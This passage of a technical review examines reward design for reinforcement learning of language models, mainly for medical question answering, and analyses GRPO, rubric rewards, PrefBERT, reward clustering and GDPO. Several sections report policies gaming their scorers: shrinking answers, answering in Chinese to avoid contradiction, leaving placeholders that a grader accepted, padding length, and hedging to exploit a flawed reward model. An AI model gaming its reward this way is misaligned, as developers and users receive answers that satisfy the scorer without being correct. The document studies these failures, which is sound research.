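The average answer shrank from 394 characters to 130. A penalty on very short answers raised the average to 216, but then 98% of answers involved no search. Ji and colleagues added a bonus of 0.1 for searching, which restored the searches, but the answers shrank again, to 141 characters. After they limited the number of steps, the policy wrote 64.4% of its answers in Chinese, apparently because a checker prompted in English was less likely to contradict them. The policy stopped doing this when it was instructed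 to answer in English.

Ji and colleagues conclude that a moderate signal, such as the classifier's 54%, is safer than a strong one, such as GPT's 86%. Their results on Qwen3-4B are evidence against this, because the same classifier labelled 85.3% of claims entailed and none of the shortcuts appeared. They suggest that a smaller policy can find fewer shortcuts. This is possible, and it fits the earlier theorem that reward variance depends on the policy as well as the scorer.

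Calling a high share of entailed claims "strong" is also misleading, because labels vary most when about half of the claims are entailed. A checker that labeled every claim "entailed" would give no more informative a reward than a checker that labeled every claim "neutral".

### Rubrics and the final answer

A rubric can penalize omissions because it lists what an answer should contain. *Improving Data and Reward Design for Scientific Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways of grading answers to open-ended science questions, including medical ones. OpenAI's o3 wrote the criteria for the paper's dataset, Dr. SCI, which has an average of 14.5 criteria for each open-ended question.

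The simplest reward was a yes/no verdict from a grader that compared the final answer with the reference. The second was Rubrics as Rewards (RaR), which Gunjal and colleagues introduced in 2025. It averages the criteria an answer meets, weighted by importance. The third, Chen and colleagues' own, adds the correctness of the final answer to the rubric:

$$R=\frac{w_{\text{ans}}\,j_{\text{ans}}+\sum_i w_i\,j_i}{w_{\text{ans}}+\sum_i w_i}$$

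Each $j$ is 1 if the answer passes that check and 0 otherwise. The weights are 4 for the final answer, 1 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones, and 0.9 for avoiding a common mistake. Qwen3-4B, a small language model, judges every check.

All three runs started from the same model and used 100,000 open-ended questions. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of the reward over 1,000 random responses after training. GPQA-Diamond is a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, and the last column shows results on the same questions without the answer options.

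| Reward | Mean | Standard deviation | GPQA-Diamond | Without options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | – | – | 47.5 | 16.3 |
| Yes/no grader | about 0.98 (calculated) | 0.124 | 42.7 | 9.8 |
| Averaged rubric (RaR) | 0.431 | 0.097 | 48.7 | 18.7 |
| Rubric and final answer | 0.459 | 0.238 | 50.8 | 23.6 |

A yes/no reward with a mean of $m$ has a variance of $m(1-m)$, so a standard deviation of 0.124 requires a mean of about 0.98 or 0.02. Chen and colleagues describe the mean as high, so it is about 0.98. The grader was accepting nearly every answer, even though the model had become worse than before training. At that rate, about 88% of the time, all eight rollouts for a question would pass and produce no update.

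In an early run, the policy learned to leave the placeholder from the instructions in its response instead of an answer, and the grader accepted it. In its written explanations, the grader attributed answers to the policy that it had never given, in one case the reference answer word for word. Chen and colleagues changed the prompt to reject placeholders, but errors remained.

They give two medical examples. The grader was oversensitive when it rejected "a benign neoplasm composed of smooth muscle cells" as the definition of a leiomyoma because the definition left out details such as the usual locations. It also accepted an answer about low haemoglobin that, by their count, gave only one of the four causes in the reference. Accepting this answer is easier to defend, since it named vitamin deficiencies and bone marrow disorders, which do lower haemoglobin.

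The reward that includes the final answer checks that answer with the same prompt, yet training with this reward improved the model. The rubric probably limited what the policy could gain by fooling the grader, because an empty answer that passes the final-answer check still fails most of the rubric's criteria.

Chen and colleagues attribute RaR's modest result to its narrow range of rewards, mostly between 0.3 and 0.7, which they say gives GRPO a less informative signal. Their figures don't establish this, because GRPO divides the reward differences between a question's rollouts by their standard deviation, which cancels the scale of the rewards. The standard deviations they report also cover many questions rather than the rollouts for one.

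Their other explanation is more convincing. A long answer can meet many criteria and still reach the wrong conclusion, and the policy learned to raise its score by writing more. Its responses grew beyond 8,192 tokens within 100 steps. With rule-based rewards, responses stayed at about 6,300 tokens and improved more.

Giving the final answer a large weight reduces this problem without removing it. One question in the dataset, about the ancestral traits of archosaurs, has 14 criteria with a total weight of 11, and the final answer has a weight of 4. A response that meets all the criteria but has the wrong final answer gets 11/15, or 0.73. One with the right final answer that meets half of the criteria by weight gets 9.5/15, or 0.63. With these weights, partial credit can make up for a wrong final answer, although Chen and colleagues write that it cannot. They mention an optional rule that would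 keep the reward below 0.5 unless the final answer is correct, which would put the second response above the first.

A clinical answer could need such a rule for more than its conclusion, because a dangerous dose would lower the score only by the weight of the dosage criterion, if the rubric has one. Decisions on individual criteria are also noisy, as the HealthBench comparisons showed for much larger graders. Chen and colleagues didn't test whether the rubric reward scores such near misses lower than correct answers.

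### A scorer trained on rated answers

Developers can also train a scorer directly on answers of different quality. In *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation*, Li, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained PrefBERT, a network of only 150 million parameters, to read the reference and the generated answer together and predict a quality rating. They used about 19,000 answers rated from 1 to 5, rescaled the ratings to run from 0 to 1, and trained with a squared-error loss.

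Cosine similarity compares two vectors that the encoder computes separately. PrefBERT reads the two texts together, which should help because it can compare a "no" in one text with its absence in the other. But it can learn to penalize such a difference only if the rated answers it trains on contain enough examples.

Li and colleagues used four rewards to train Qwen2.5 models with GRPO on general questions and instructions. The reference answers averaged 185 words. The table shows how often the 3-billion-parameter models' answers earned at least 4 out of 5 from GPT-4 and from people. The human raters were four of the paper's authors, who didn't know which model had written each answer.

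| Reward | GPT-4: 4 or better | People: 4 or better | Words per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 53.2% | 37.8% | 194 |
| ROUGE-L | 40.7% | 41.7% | 182 |
| BERTScore | 47.9% | 41.5% | 180 |
| GRM-LLaMA-3B (preference model) | 71.6% | 31.7% | 710 |
| PrefBERT | 70.7% | 51.0% | 258 |

PrefBERT was the only reward that led to a clear improvement in both GPT-4's and people's ratings. The preference-trained reward model favored length, and within 60 steps the policy trained with it was writing answers as long as the limit allowed. GPT-4 rated these long answers highly but people did not, so a grader used for evaluation can have the same faults as a reward model.

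In the human evaluation, PrefBERT's overall 51.0% is lower than its result on each of the three datasets (55% to 60%). An average can't be lower than every result it combines, so PrefBERT's real advantage may be larger. Some of that advantage may come from layout, since PrefBERT's policy used structured formatting in 81% of its answers, compared with 29% for the untrained model, and the raters often found such answers more readable.

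Training the 1.5-billion-parameter model with similarity rewards cut its success rate, as judged by GPT-4, from 38.9% to 6.5% with BERTScore and 8.8% with ROUGE-L. Training it with PrefBERT raised the rate to 65.4%. This is some of the clearest evidence that the choice of scorer matters, but the test used long answers to general questions, so it provides little evidence about clinical facts.

Li and colleagues suspect that the similarity rewards gave too weak a signal, because the average reward rose during training by only 0.05 for ROUGE-L and 0.25 for BERTScore. But that rise doesn't measure the spread among the four rollouts for one question, and the smaller model's large drop looks more like learning the wrong thing than learning slowly. The researchers illustrate PrefBERT's better discrimination with an example of a good and a bad response, but their main comparison is between trained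 policies, so it doesn't show whether PrefBERT is better at telling good responses from bad ones or just favors a certain style.

### Clear rewards next to noisy ones

Developers of medical models often combine an uncertain score with one they trust more. In *MediX-R1*, Mullappilly, Kurpath and colleagues (2026) trained models to answer questions about medical images and text with four rewards, each either 0 or 1. For the first, Qwen3-4B judges whether the model's answer matches the reference answer. The second is 1 if the cosine similarity of the two answers' medical embeddings is at least 0.8. The other two check the format and whether the model has named the type of image, such as CT or X-ray.

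The threshold makes the similarity score coarse by design. All four answers in the first section's pneumothorax example had similarities above 0.8, so the true answer and the three wrong ones would all get 1. The score is completely insensitive to the differences between them, but this does little harm when the grader is right, because the grader's verdict then determines their order. Tiny differences between high similarities can't affect the advantages, unlike in the rewards of MedCCO and ARMed.

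As in RSIMed, similarity can still determine the advantages when every rollout is wrong. A negated answer with a similarity of 0.95 would then receive a higher advantage than an unrelated diagnosis with 0.75.

Mullappilly and colleagues report that combining the rewards improved accuracy, reduced reward hacking and made training steadier. Their 8-billion-parameter model averaged 68.8% over 17 benchmarks, slightly more than the 68.4% of Google's larger medical model, MedGemma 27B. That comparison is between whole systems, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the reward. The judge in the evaluation was Qwen3-14B, a larger model from the same family as the grader used in training, so the two may make similar mistakes.

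Other evaluations of MediX-R1 conflict. According to Middle East AI News' *MBZUAI researchers advance medical AI, cut AI training costs*, doctors preferred MediX-R1 in 72.7% of blind reviews. But *GRASP* (2026), which combines reinforcement learning with imitation of short reference answers, reports that MediX-R1 trailed the GRASP model by more than 20 points on open-ended questions. *GRASP* relies partly on exact match, which penalizes correct answers written as full sentences, so some of the gap may be due to style. Neither doctors' preferences nor match rates show whether a model's reward separated correct answers from near misses.

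A training run can also combine questions that give clear rewards with questions that give noisy ones. In *Training Medical QA Models Based on Mixed Rewards*, Qiu, Ting and colleagues (2025) mixed multiple-choice questions, which have an unambiguous right answer, with open-ended ones. They scored the open-ended answers with a language-model grader or with Jaccard similarity, which is the number of distinct words two texts share divided by the number of distinct words in the two texts combined. They expected the multiple-choice questions to stabilize training, and report that the mixture consistently improved medical question answering for models of different sizes.

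Multiple-choice questions can't correct the scoring of the open-ended ones. In the pneumothorax example, the negated answer has a Jaccard similarity of 0.67 with the reference, while the correct paraphrase has 0.11. If the training compares rollouts for the same question, as GRPO does, it will still favor the negated answer. The multiple-choice questions might, however, strengthen the policy's medical knowledge, so that it writes fewer wrong answers for the noisy score to reward.

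Even that benefit may not carry over fully from one kind of question to another. *On the Robustness of Answer Formats in Medical Reasoning Models* (Taveekitworachai, 2025) compared training methods on the same base model with matched data. Results across multiple-choice, open-ended and ranked-list answers were often less stable with reinforcement learning than with supervised fine-tuning, and how much less depended strongly on the reward.

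### Shared concept codes

A medical vocabulary can detect some differences that embeddings blur. The Unified Medical Language System (UMLS) gives each medical concept a code, so that "heart attack" and "myocardial infarction" share one code while "heparin" and "warfarin" have different ones. Tanna and Jindal (2026), in *Ontology Concept Overlap as a Training Signal*, used a program called scispaCy to find the codes in the reference and in the policy's answer. If $C_{\text{ref}}$ and $C_{\text{gen}}$ are the two sets of codes, the reward is

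$$R_{\text{concept}}=\frac{2\,|C_{\text{gen}}\cap C_{\text{ref}}|}{|C_{\text{gen}}|+|C_{\text{ref}}|}$$

The answer "warfarin" scores 0 when the reference is "heparin", although the two names have similar embeddings. A correct synonym scores 1, which also addresses oversensitivity.

A set of concepts leaves out everything else in an answer, including negation and word order. "Pneumothorax" and "no pneumothorax" name the same finding, so whichever answer is false would probably still get full marks or close to it. "Effusion but no pneumothorax" and "pneumothorax but no effusion" would get the same score. Tanna and Jindal acknowledge that an answer with the right concepts in a nonsensical order scores well. ScispaCy also makes mistakes. On a labelled clinical sample, 78% of the concepts it reported were right, and it found 67% of those present.

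To cover what the codes miss, Tanna and Jindal add a language-model grader with a weight of 0.6, compared with 0.3 for the concepts and 0.1 for a term that penalizes repetition. The grader, Phi-3-mini, assigns a probability $p_k$ to each score from 0 to 5, and its part of the reward is

$$R_{\text{grader}}=1-\frac{H(p)}{\log_2 6} \qquad H(p)=-\sum_{k=0}^{5}p_k\log_2 p_k$$

The entropy $H$ is zero whenever the grader gives 100% probability to one score, so an answer gets the full reward of 1 whether that score is 0 or 5. A good answer gets only 0.62 if the grader gives 60% probability to a score of 5 and 40% to a score of 4. Tanna and Jindal say that they reward certainty about high scores, so their code may differ from the formula. If it doesn't, the reward doesn't distinguish the best answers from the worst.

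Small models were trained on medical exam questions with the answer options removed. The table shows Phi-3-mini's results on 500 test questions, averaged over three runs except for the untrained model.

| Training | Exact match | Word-overlap F1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.560 | 0.070 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.680 | 0.145 |
| GRPO, grader without concepts | 0.667 | 0.162 |
| GRPO, concepts without grader | 0.592 | 0.143 |
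| GRPO, both | 0.700 | 0.202 |

Tanna and Jindal credit the concept reward with the rise in exact match from 0.667 to 0.700, saying that it catches substituted drugs. They point out that the rise is not statistically significant (p = 0.18), and neither is the difference from supervised fine-tuning (p = 0.41). They didn't count substituted drugs before and after training, so their explanation is a guess.

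They rely more on the rise in F1, but the average F1 is lower than the share of exact matches. That would be impossible if "exact match" meant a word-for-word match, which has an F1 of 1. Presumably it counts any answer that contains the reference. In that case, F1 could rise just because answers got shorter. An answer that contains a three-word reference has an F1 of 0.15 if it is 38 words long and 0.20 if it is 27 words long. The penalty on padding and repetition might therefore raise F1 by shortening answers, without any gain in medical accuracy.

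Before training, Tanna and Jindal tested the scores on 500 answers from the untrained Phi-3-mini. The rank correlation with exact match was 0.31 for the grader, 0.38 for the concept score and 0.44 for the weighted combination. This measures discrimination more directly than anything in the other grader and rubric studies here. However, it compares answers to different questions, while GRPO needs a score that separates answers to the same question.

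## Training experiments that change how score differences are used

Developers who can't replace a scorer can still change how the training code uses its scores. One view is that the scores should be more spread out, because Razin and colleagues proved that training can be very slow when reward variance is low. Viswanathan and colleagues argue instead that spread helps only when it separates answers of different quality, and does harm when it separates equally good ones.

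Their Wimbledon question, described in the first section, illustrates the dispute. Suppose a policy's rollouts name five of the correct players and both wrong ones. About 60% of the variance in Skywork V1's rewards for these seven names lies among the correct names or between the two wrong ones, even though the rewards' standard deviation of about 8 looks like a strong signal. GRPO would make two of the correct names less likely, and would discourage one of them, Robert Farah, slightly more than Jack Sock, a wrong answer.

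### Perfect rankings can still be oversensitive

Viswanathan and colleagues describe a reward with a simple model:

$$r(a) = s\,u(a) + d + \eta(a)$$

Here $u(a)$ is the answer's true utility, a whole number as before, $s$ is the difference in reward between neighbouring levels of utility, $d$ is a constant and $\eta(a)$ is an error. They call the error "noise", but a given answer always has the same error, so a policy can learn to write answers with favourable errors. They assume that every error is smaller than $s/2$.

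Under this assumption, the reward model always ranks a better answer above a worse one, because their rewards differ by at least $s$ before the errors and two errors together are always smaller than $s$. The model would score 100% on a benchmark of better and worse answers, but it would almost never give two equally good answers the same reward.

Treating small gaps as ties helps only up to a point. If the errors are uniformly distributed and the tolerance $\epsilon$ is in units of $s$, then for answers one level apart

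$$D(\epsilon) = 1-\frac{\epsilon^2}{2} \qquad \text{Spec}(\epsilon) = \epsilon\,(2-\epsilon)$$

A larger tolerance raises specificity and lowers discriminative ability. Their average, the combined score, is $\frac12+\epsilon-\frac34\epsilon^2$. It peaks at 5/6 when $\epsilon = 2/3$, where discriminative ability is 7/9 and specificity is 8/9. Rounding the rewards gives a higher combined score, at least when answers are simply right or wrong. In that case, a threshold halfway between the two average rewards gives every right answer 1 and every wrong answer 0, for a combined score of 1.

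GRPO doesn't treat nearly equal scores as ties, so the errors' share of the variance probably matters more for training than the bound of 5/6. Uniform errors have a variance of $s^2/12$. If half of the rollouts are right, the difference between right and wrong adds $s^2/4$, so the errors account for a quarter of the total. If all the rollouts are right, the errors account for all of the variance, and dividing by the standard deviation still produces a full-sized update. Rounding the rewards makes the scores in such a group equal, so the group produces no update.

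The assumption of small errors rules out insensitivity, because no error could raise a wrong answer's score to that of a right one. In an appendix, Viswanathan and colleagues allow normally distributed errors of any size. The result then depends on the ratio of $s$ to the standard deviation of the errors. The table, calculated from their model, shows the percentage of pairs of one right and one wrong answer that have each outcome.

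| Ratio | Raw: right order | Raw: wrong order | Rounded: right order | Rounded: tie | Rounded: wrong order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 99.8 | 0.2 | 95.5 | 4.4 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 92.1 | 7.9 | 70.8 | 26.7 | 2.5 |
| 1 | 76.0 | 24.0 | 47.8 | 42.7 | 9.5 |

They prove that rounding raises the combined score at every ratio, for any tolerance below $s$, but this is of limited use for an insensitive scorer. At a ratio of 1, rounding removes most of the wrongly ordered pairs, but it also turns more than a third of the correctly ordered ones into ties. The scorer's combined score is then 53%, barely above the 50% of a scorer that gives every answer the same number.

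### Reward clustering

Nobody knows the true average rewards, so developers can't set the ideal threshold directly. Viswanathan and colleagues instead estimate which rewards are close enough to count as equal. Their algorithm, reward clustering, doesn't require further training of the reward model.

1. The reward model scores each rollout in the group.
2. It scores each rollout four more times with Monte Carlo dropout, which switches off a random 2% of the network's units each time. The standard deviation of these scores, $\sigma_i$, is a rough measure of the model's uncertainty.
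3. For each pair of rollouts, the code estimates the probability that the two rewards differ by less than a chosen amount $\Delta$.
4. It groups the rollouts into clusters in which every pair exceeds a minimum probability $p^*$.
5. It ranks the clusters by their average reward and replaces each rollout's reward with the rank of its cluster, a whole number.

If the uncertainties are normally distributed and independent, the probability in the third step is

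$$P(|r_i-r_j|<\Delta)=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\Delta-(\mu_i-\mu_j)}{\sqrt{\sigma_i^2+\sigma_j^2}}\right)-\Phi\!\left(\frac{-\Delta-(\mu_i-\mu_j)}{\sqrt{\sigma_i^2+\sigma_j^2}}\right)$$

where $\mu_i$ is the estimated reward and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The extra scoring lengthened GRPO training by about 15%.

For Skywork V1, Viswanathan and colleagues set $\Delta$ to 10 and $p^*$ to 0.8. The next table applies these settings to the seven Wimbledon names, assuming an uncertainty of 2 for each.

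| Name | Correct? | Reward | Advantage | Cluster | Advantage after clustering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novak Djokovic | yes | −1.3 | +1.39 | upper | +1.15 |
| Barbora Strýcová | yes | −1.7 | +1.34 | upper | +1.15 |
| Hsieh Su-wei | yes | −8.2 | +0.52 | upper | +1.15 |
| Juan Sebastián Cabal | yes | −15.4 | −0.38 | lower | −0.87 |
| Jack Sock | no | −18.8 | −0.81 | lower | −0.87 |
| Robert Farah | yes | −19.3 | −0.87 | lower | −0.87 |
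| Martina Hingis | no | −21.9 | −1.20 | lower | −0.87 |

Clustering removes the arbitrary preference among the first three names. It does not help Farah, and it discourages Cabal, a correct answer, more than twice as strongly as the raw rewards did. The algorithm can remove differences between scores, but it cannot identify which low-scoring answers should have scored higher.

### Clustering on the Ties subset

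Viswanathan and colleagues tested clustering on the Ties subset of *RewardBench 2*, whose questions have several correct answers. They chose $\Delta$ and $p^*$ using only 13 prompts they wrote themselves. Each table cell gives the raw and clustered results in percent. The official score is the benchmark's own metric.

| Reward model | Discriminative ability | Specificity | Official score |
|---|---|---|---|
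| Skywork V1 | 99.2 → 97.4 | 42.4 → 52.5 | 80.2 → 69.8 |
| Skywork V2 | 98.1 → 96.0 | 45.2 → 50.4 | 71.4 → 56.7 |
| GRM | 97.0 → 82.6 | 41.4 → 78.5 | 67.7 → 45.1 |
| ArmoRM | 93.3 → 85.4 | 35.4 → 56.0 | 49.4 → 43.7 |

The average of discriminative ability and specificity rose for all four models, by between 1.5 and 11.4 points. Averaging several dropout scores without clustering them didn't help, so the gain came from the clustering. The size of the gain is less certain for Skywork V1. Its average is 74.9% in the main results, but in an appendix that varies the number of dropout samples, it is 70.9% with the usual four, practically the same as the 70.8% from raw scores.

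The official score fell for every model. Viswanathan and colleagues explain that the score tolerates some oversensitivity and so misses part of the benefit, but this doesn't account for the fall. Most of it came from the accuracy part of the score, which is the share of prompts on which every correct answer outscores every incorrect one. For GRM, this share dropped from 83.3% to 35.3%. Clustering was meant to cure oversensitivity, but it must have introduced insensitivity on nearly half of the prompts by putting at least one correct answer level with a wrong one, or below it.

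### Training on clustered rewards

To test whether clustering prevents reward hacking, Viswanathan and colleagues built reward models with a known flaw. In most training comparisons, the preferred answer followed the user's instructions and the other didn't. In the remaining 10% or 20%, the answers were equally correct, and the preferred one contained hedges such as "possibly".

When 20% of comparisons were about hedging, a policy trained on the raw rewards at first got better at following instructions, then got worse as it hedged more. Its answer to a riddle about a casino became "You could be a Casino possibly". A policy trained on clustered rewards hedged less and kept following instructions. Limiting the most extreme rewards worked well when 10% of comparisons were about hedging, but very badly at 20%.

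This result depends on hedging affecting the reward less than correctness does, because clustering merges close rewards whatever causes the gap between them. In the *RM-Bench* example about Schrödinger's cat, a factual error lowered the reward by only 0.01, so almost any setting of $\Delta$ would merge the right and wrong answers.

The main experiment used the four public reward models to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with GRPO and eight rollouts. Half of the 60,000 prompts came from instruction-following and mathematics datasets, and half came from real chatbot conversations. Viswanathan and colleagues tested the trained models on IFEval (following precise instructions), GSM8K (school mathematics) and MATH (competition mathematics), where the untrained model scored 77.5, 77.3 and 47.2. The four reward models, three benchmarks and two strengths of the penalty for drifting from the reference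 model gave 24 comparisons. Clustering scored higher by more than one standard deviation in 10 of them, and Viswanathan and colleagues count the other 14 as no worse.

The table shows the MATH results, with means and standard deviations over three runs.

| Reward model | Weak penalty: raw | Weak penalty: clustered | Strong penalty: raw | Strong penalty: clustered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork V1 | 48.0 ± 1.3 | 49.6 ± 0.5 | 51.9 ± 0.3 | 52.6 ± 0.4 |
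| Skywork V2 | 50.1 ± 1.6 | 47.8 ± 1.5 | 51.6 ± 0.8 | 33.4 ± 28.3 |
| GRM | 39.5 ± 0.9 | 45.9 ± 1.4 | 48.5 ± 0.3 | 49.0 ± 0.5 |
| ArmoRM | 19.1 ± 27.0 | 38.0 ± 2.3 | 20.8 ± 16.8 | 45.1 ± 1.5 |

The claim of "zero regressions" is too generous. With Skywork V2 and the strong penalty, clustering lowered the mean from 51.6 to 33.4. This drop is statistically insignificant only because one of the three runs failed, which made the standard deviation very large. The policy from the failed run answered the example questions in the prompt instead of the actual question. Some policies trained on raw rewards failed in the same way.

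Clustering seems to prevent damage more than it improves learning. Its largest gains were with ArmoRM, but those policies still scored below the untrained model's 47.2. With GRM, strengthening the penalty raised the raw result from 39.5 to 48.5, a bigger improvement than clustering achieved under the weak penalty. These experiments used only one base model, and none of the tests measured clinical errors. Still, the results are evidence against the view that more spread in scores is always better, because clustering discards score differences and usually did not make the policies worse.

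### One group of scores, merged and stretched

ARMed's adaptive reward widens the gaps between scores around a threshold, the reverse of clustering. In the invented example below, the correct answer is a left pneumothorax and a similarity scorer has scored four rollouts. "Merged" gives the GRPO advantages if clustering treats the top three scores as equal, and "Stretched" gives them after ARMed's mapping with a threshold of 0.98.

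| Answer | Correct? | Score | Raw | Merged | Stretched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left pneumothorax | yes | 0.985 | +0.73 | +0.58 | +1.54 |
| Air in the left pleural space | yes | 0.979 | +0.56 | +0.58 | +0.11 |
| Right pneumothorax | no | 0.975 | +0.44 | +0.58 | −0.44 |
| Enlarged heart | no | 0.900 | −1.72 | −1.73 | −1.20 |

Merging rewards the wrong answer as strongly as the two correct ones, even though the scorer had ranked all three correctly. Stretching makes the wrong answer less likely, as it should, but it also puts the two correct answers 1.43 apart. They differ only in wording, yet the gap between them is more than twice as large as the gap between the paraphrase and the wrong answer.

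Now suppose the scorer swaps the middle two scores. Stretching then gives the wrong side +0.11 and the correct paraphrase −0.44, while merging still gives both +0.58. So stretching is better if the scorer usually ranks answers with close scores correctly, and merging is better if their order is close to random. Developers can't tell which is true from the scores alone, so they need pairs of answers whose meaning they know, preferably from the policy's own rollouts.

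### Normalizing each reward separately

Developers can also change how the parts of a composite reward combine. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) point out in *GDPO* that GRPO loses information when it adds the rewards before normalizing the total. Suppose each group has two rollouts, scored on two rewards that are each 0 or 1. If the first rollout earns nothing, the group's totals are (0, 1) when the second earns one reward and (0, 2) when it earns both, but both pairs normalize to the same values.

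With the sample standard deviation, which divides by one less than the number of rollouts, the totals (0, 1) have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.71, so the advantages are (−0.71, +0.71). The totals (0, 2) have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1.41, which gives the same advantages. The policy's update is therefore no stronger for satisfying both goals than for satisfying one.

GDPO normalizes each reward within the group before adding:

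$$A_i = \sum_k w_k\,\frac{r_{k,i}-\text{mean}(r_k)}{\text{std}(r_k)}$$

The first group's advantages are still (−0.71, +0.71), but the second group's are now (−1.41, +1.41). Normalizing again over the whole training batch stops the advantages from growing with the number of rewards, without changing the order within a group.

GDPO doesn't recover every distinction. If three rollouts score (1, 1, 0) on one reward and (0, 0, 1) on another, their totals are equal. The second reward is one minus the first, so with equal weights the normalized values cancel and all three advantages are zero, although Liu, Dong and colleagues say they would be non-zero.

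They tested the method on tool calling, in which a model writes commands for outside software. One reward, from −3 to 3, measured whether the calls were correct, and the other was 1 for the right format and 0 otherwise. The table gives averages over five runs, in percent.

| Qwen2.5-Instruct | Training | Average accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | none | 17.88 | 4.74 |
| 1.5B | GRPO | 30.18 | 76.33 |
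| 1.5B | GRPO without division | 29.26 | 0 |
| 1.5B | GDPO | 32.81 | 80.66 |
| 3B | none | 31.90 | 58.37 |
| 3B | GRPO | 39.20 | 81.64 |
| 3B | GDPO | 40.87 | 82.23 |

GDPO's advantage over GRPO is modest, at 2.6 points for the smaller model and 1.7 for the larger. More surprisingly, the model trained without division never learned the format, probably because the format reward is small next to the correctness reward, and division makes it count fully whenever the correctness rewards tie. The same effect is how a prediction reward ruined the household agents described earlier. It helps here because the format check is reliable and the developers want the format.

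Separate normalization doesn't stop a policy from optimizing an easy reward at the expense of a hard one. When Liu, Dong and colleagues rewarded both correct mathematics and short responses, the policies first learned to write short responses, and halving the weight on length hardly changed this. Giving the length reward only for correct answers worked better. With GDPO, it raised a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on AIME, a mathematics competition, from 53.1% to 57.7%. This condition is similar to multiplying similarity by correctness, as Tziakouri and Menolascina did.

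These rewards all come from programs that check the output. *BalCapRL* (Ye, Saveris and colleagues, 2026) instead applied GDPO to continuous rewards from language-model graders while training models to describe images. The graders scored the share of a caption's claims that were true and useful, the share of a reference caption that it covered, and how well it read. On DCScore, a measure of correctness and completeness, the untrained 3-billion-parameter model scored 43.3. Training raised this to 52.0 with GDPO but lowered it to 38.0 with ordinary GRPO.

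The GRPO policy scored below the untrained model, which suggests that it learned a bad habit and didn't just learn slowly. Its captions averaged 96 words or tokens, compared with 131 before training and 203 with GDPO, so it may have learned to avoid mistakes by writing less. A run with GDPO but no length control showed much the same pattern, with a DCScore of 39.0. GDPO alone therefore isn't enough, and the comparison doesn't show that it made the graders' scores more informative.

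When a scorer is insensitive, GDPO can enlarge its errors enough to outweigh a reliable reward. Suppose a True/False grader gives four rollouts 1, 0, 0 and 0, and a similarity scorer gives them 0.981, 0.983, 0.985 and 0.987. If GRPO adds the two rewards first, the correct answer gets +1.73 and the others get about −0.58. GDPO, using the same formula for the spread, turns the similarity scores into values from −1.34 to +1.34 before adding. The correct answer then gets +0.39, while the wrong answer with the highest similarity gets +0.76. A small weight on similarity would prevent this, but developers would again be choosing by hand how much to trust each score.

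### Choosing questions by reward variance

Wang and colleagues leave the scores unchanged but select which questions the policy learns from. At each training step, they rank the questions by the variance of each question's rewards and keep the highest-ranked ones until these account for a set share of the total variance, such as 90%. In one setting, this kept an average of 3.2 questions out of 8.

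They tested the filter on four tasks. With PPO and a 3-billion-parameter model, the best success rate rose from 12.9% to 28.9% on Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, and from 67.0% to 77.9% on FrozenLake, a navigation task with slippery ground. It barely changed on two mathematics tasks that the model could already do. The average gain across all four was 6.9 points with PPO, 3.7 with GRPO and 0.8 with Dr. GRPO, which doesn't divide by the spread. These figures are uncertain, since another table in the paper gives 23.6% for Sokoban with a filter of the same strength.

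A more direct test compared four Sokoban runs, each trained only on the questions in one quarter of the variance ranking. From the highest-variance quarter to the lowest, the success rates were 21.1%, 19.5%, 10.7% and 11.0%. Another run kept all the questions but only the half of the rollouts with the highest and lowest rewards, which increased the reward spread on every question. It reached 16.8%, compared with 12.9% for no filter and 23.6% for filtering questions, so selecting questions whose rewards already varied widely worked better than artificially widening the spread.

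The filter stopped helping when the rewards depended mostly on luck. When Wang and colleagues made the ground in FrozenLake more slippery, the filter helped until about half of the movement was random, but no longer helped at 80%. It also did harm when all the questions had similar variances, lowering the success rate of GRPO on FrozenLake by 3 points in one setting and 5 in another.

The rewards in this experiment came from the rules of the tasks, so apart from luck, a difference in reward was a difference in performance. Viswanathan and colleagues also consider this kind of spread useful. The filter's success therefore doesn't show that more spread teaches better when the scorer is learned. With a learned scorer, the same filter could choose badly. If every rollout for the Wimbledon question named one of the five correct players above, Skywork V1's rewards would still have a variance of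 52, compared with 63 when the two wrong names are included. The filter would rank the question highly although the policy had nothing left to learn from it. It would drop a question on which the policy guesses whether a pneumothorax is on the left or the right and the scorer gives both answers the same reward.

Developers can exclude some bad groups of rollouts from training by requiring at least one correct answer in each group. In *LightningRL*, Hu, Jin and colleagues (2026) train models that write several tokens at once, using one reward for correctness and one for speed. They found that when every rollout is wrong, the speed reward dominates the total and the policy can learn to give fast, wrong answers. Their code therefore skips a question unless its rollouts differ enough in speed and at least one is correct. When every diagnosis in a group is wrong, the same rule would prevent similarity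 scores from determining which one training favors, but it requires a correctness check that the developers can trust.
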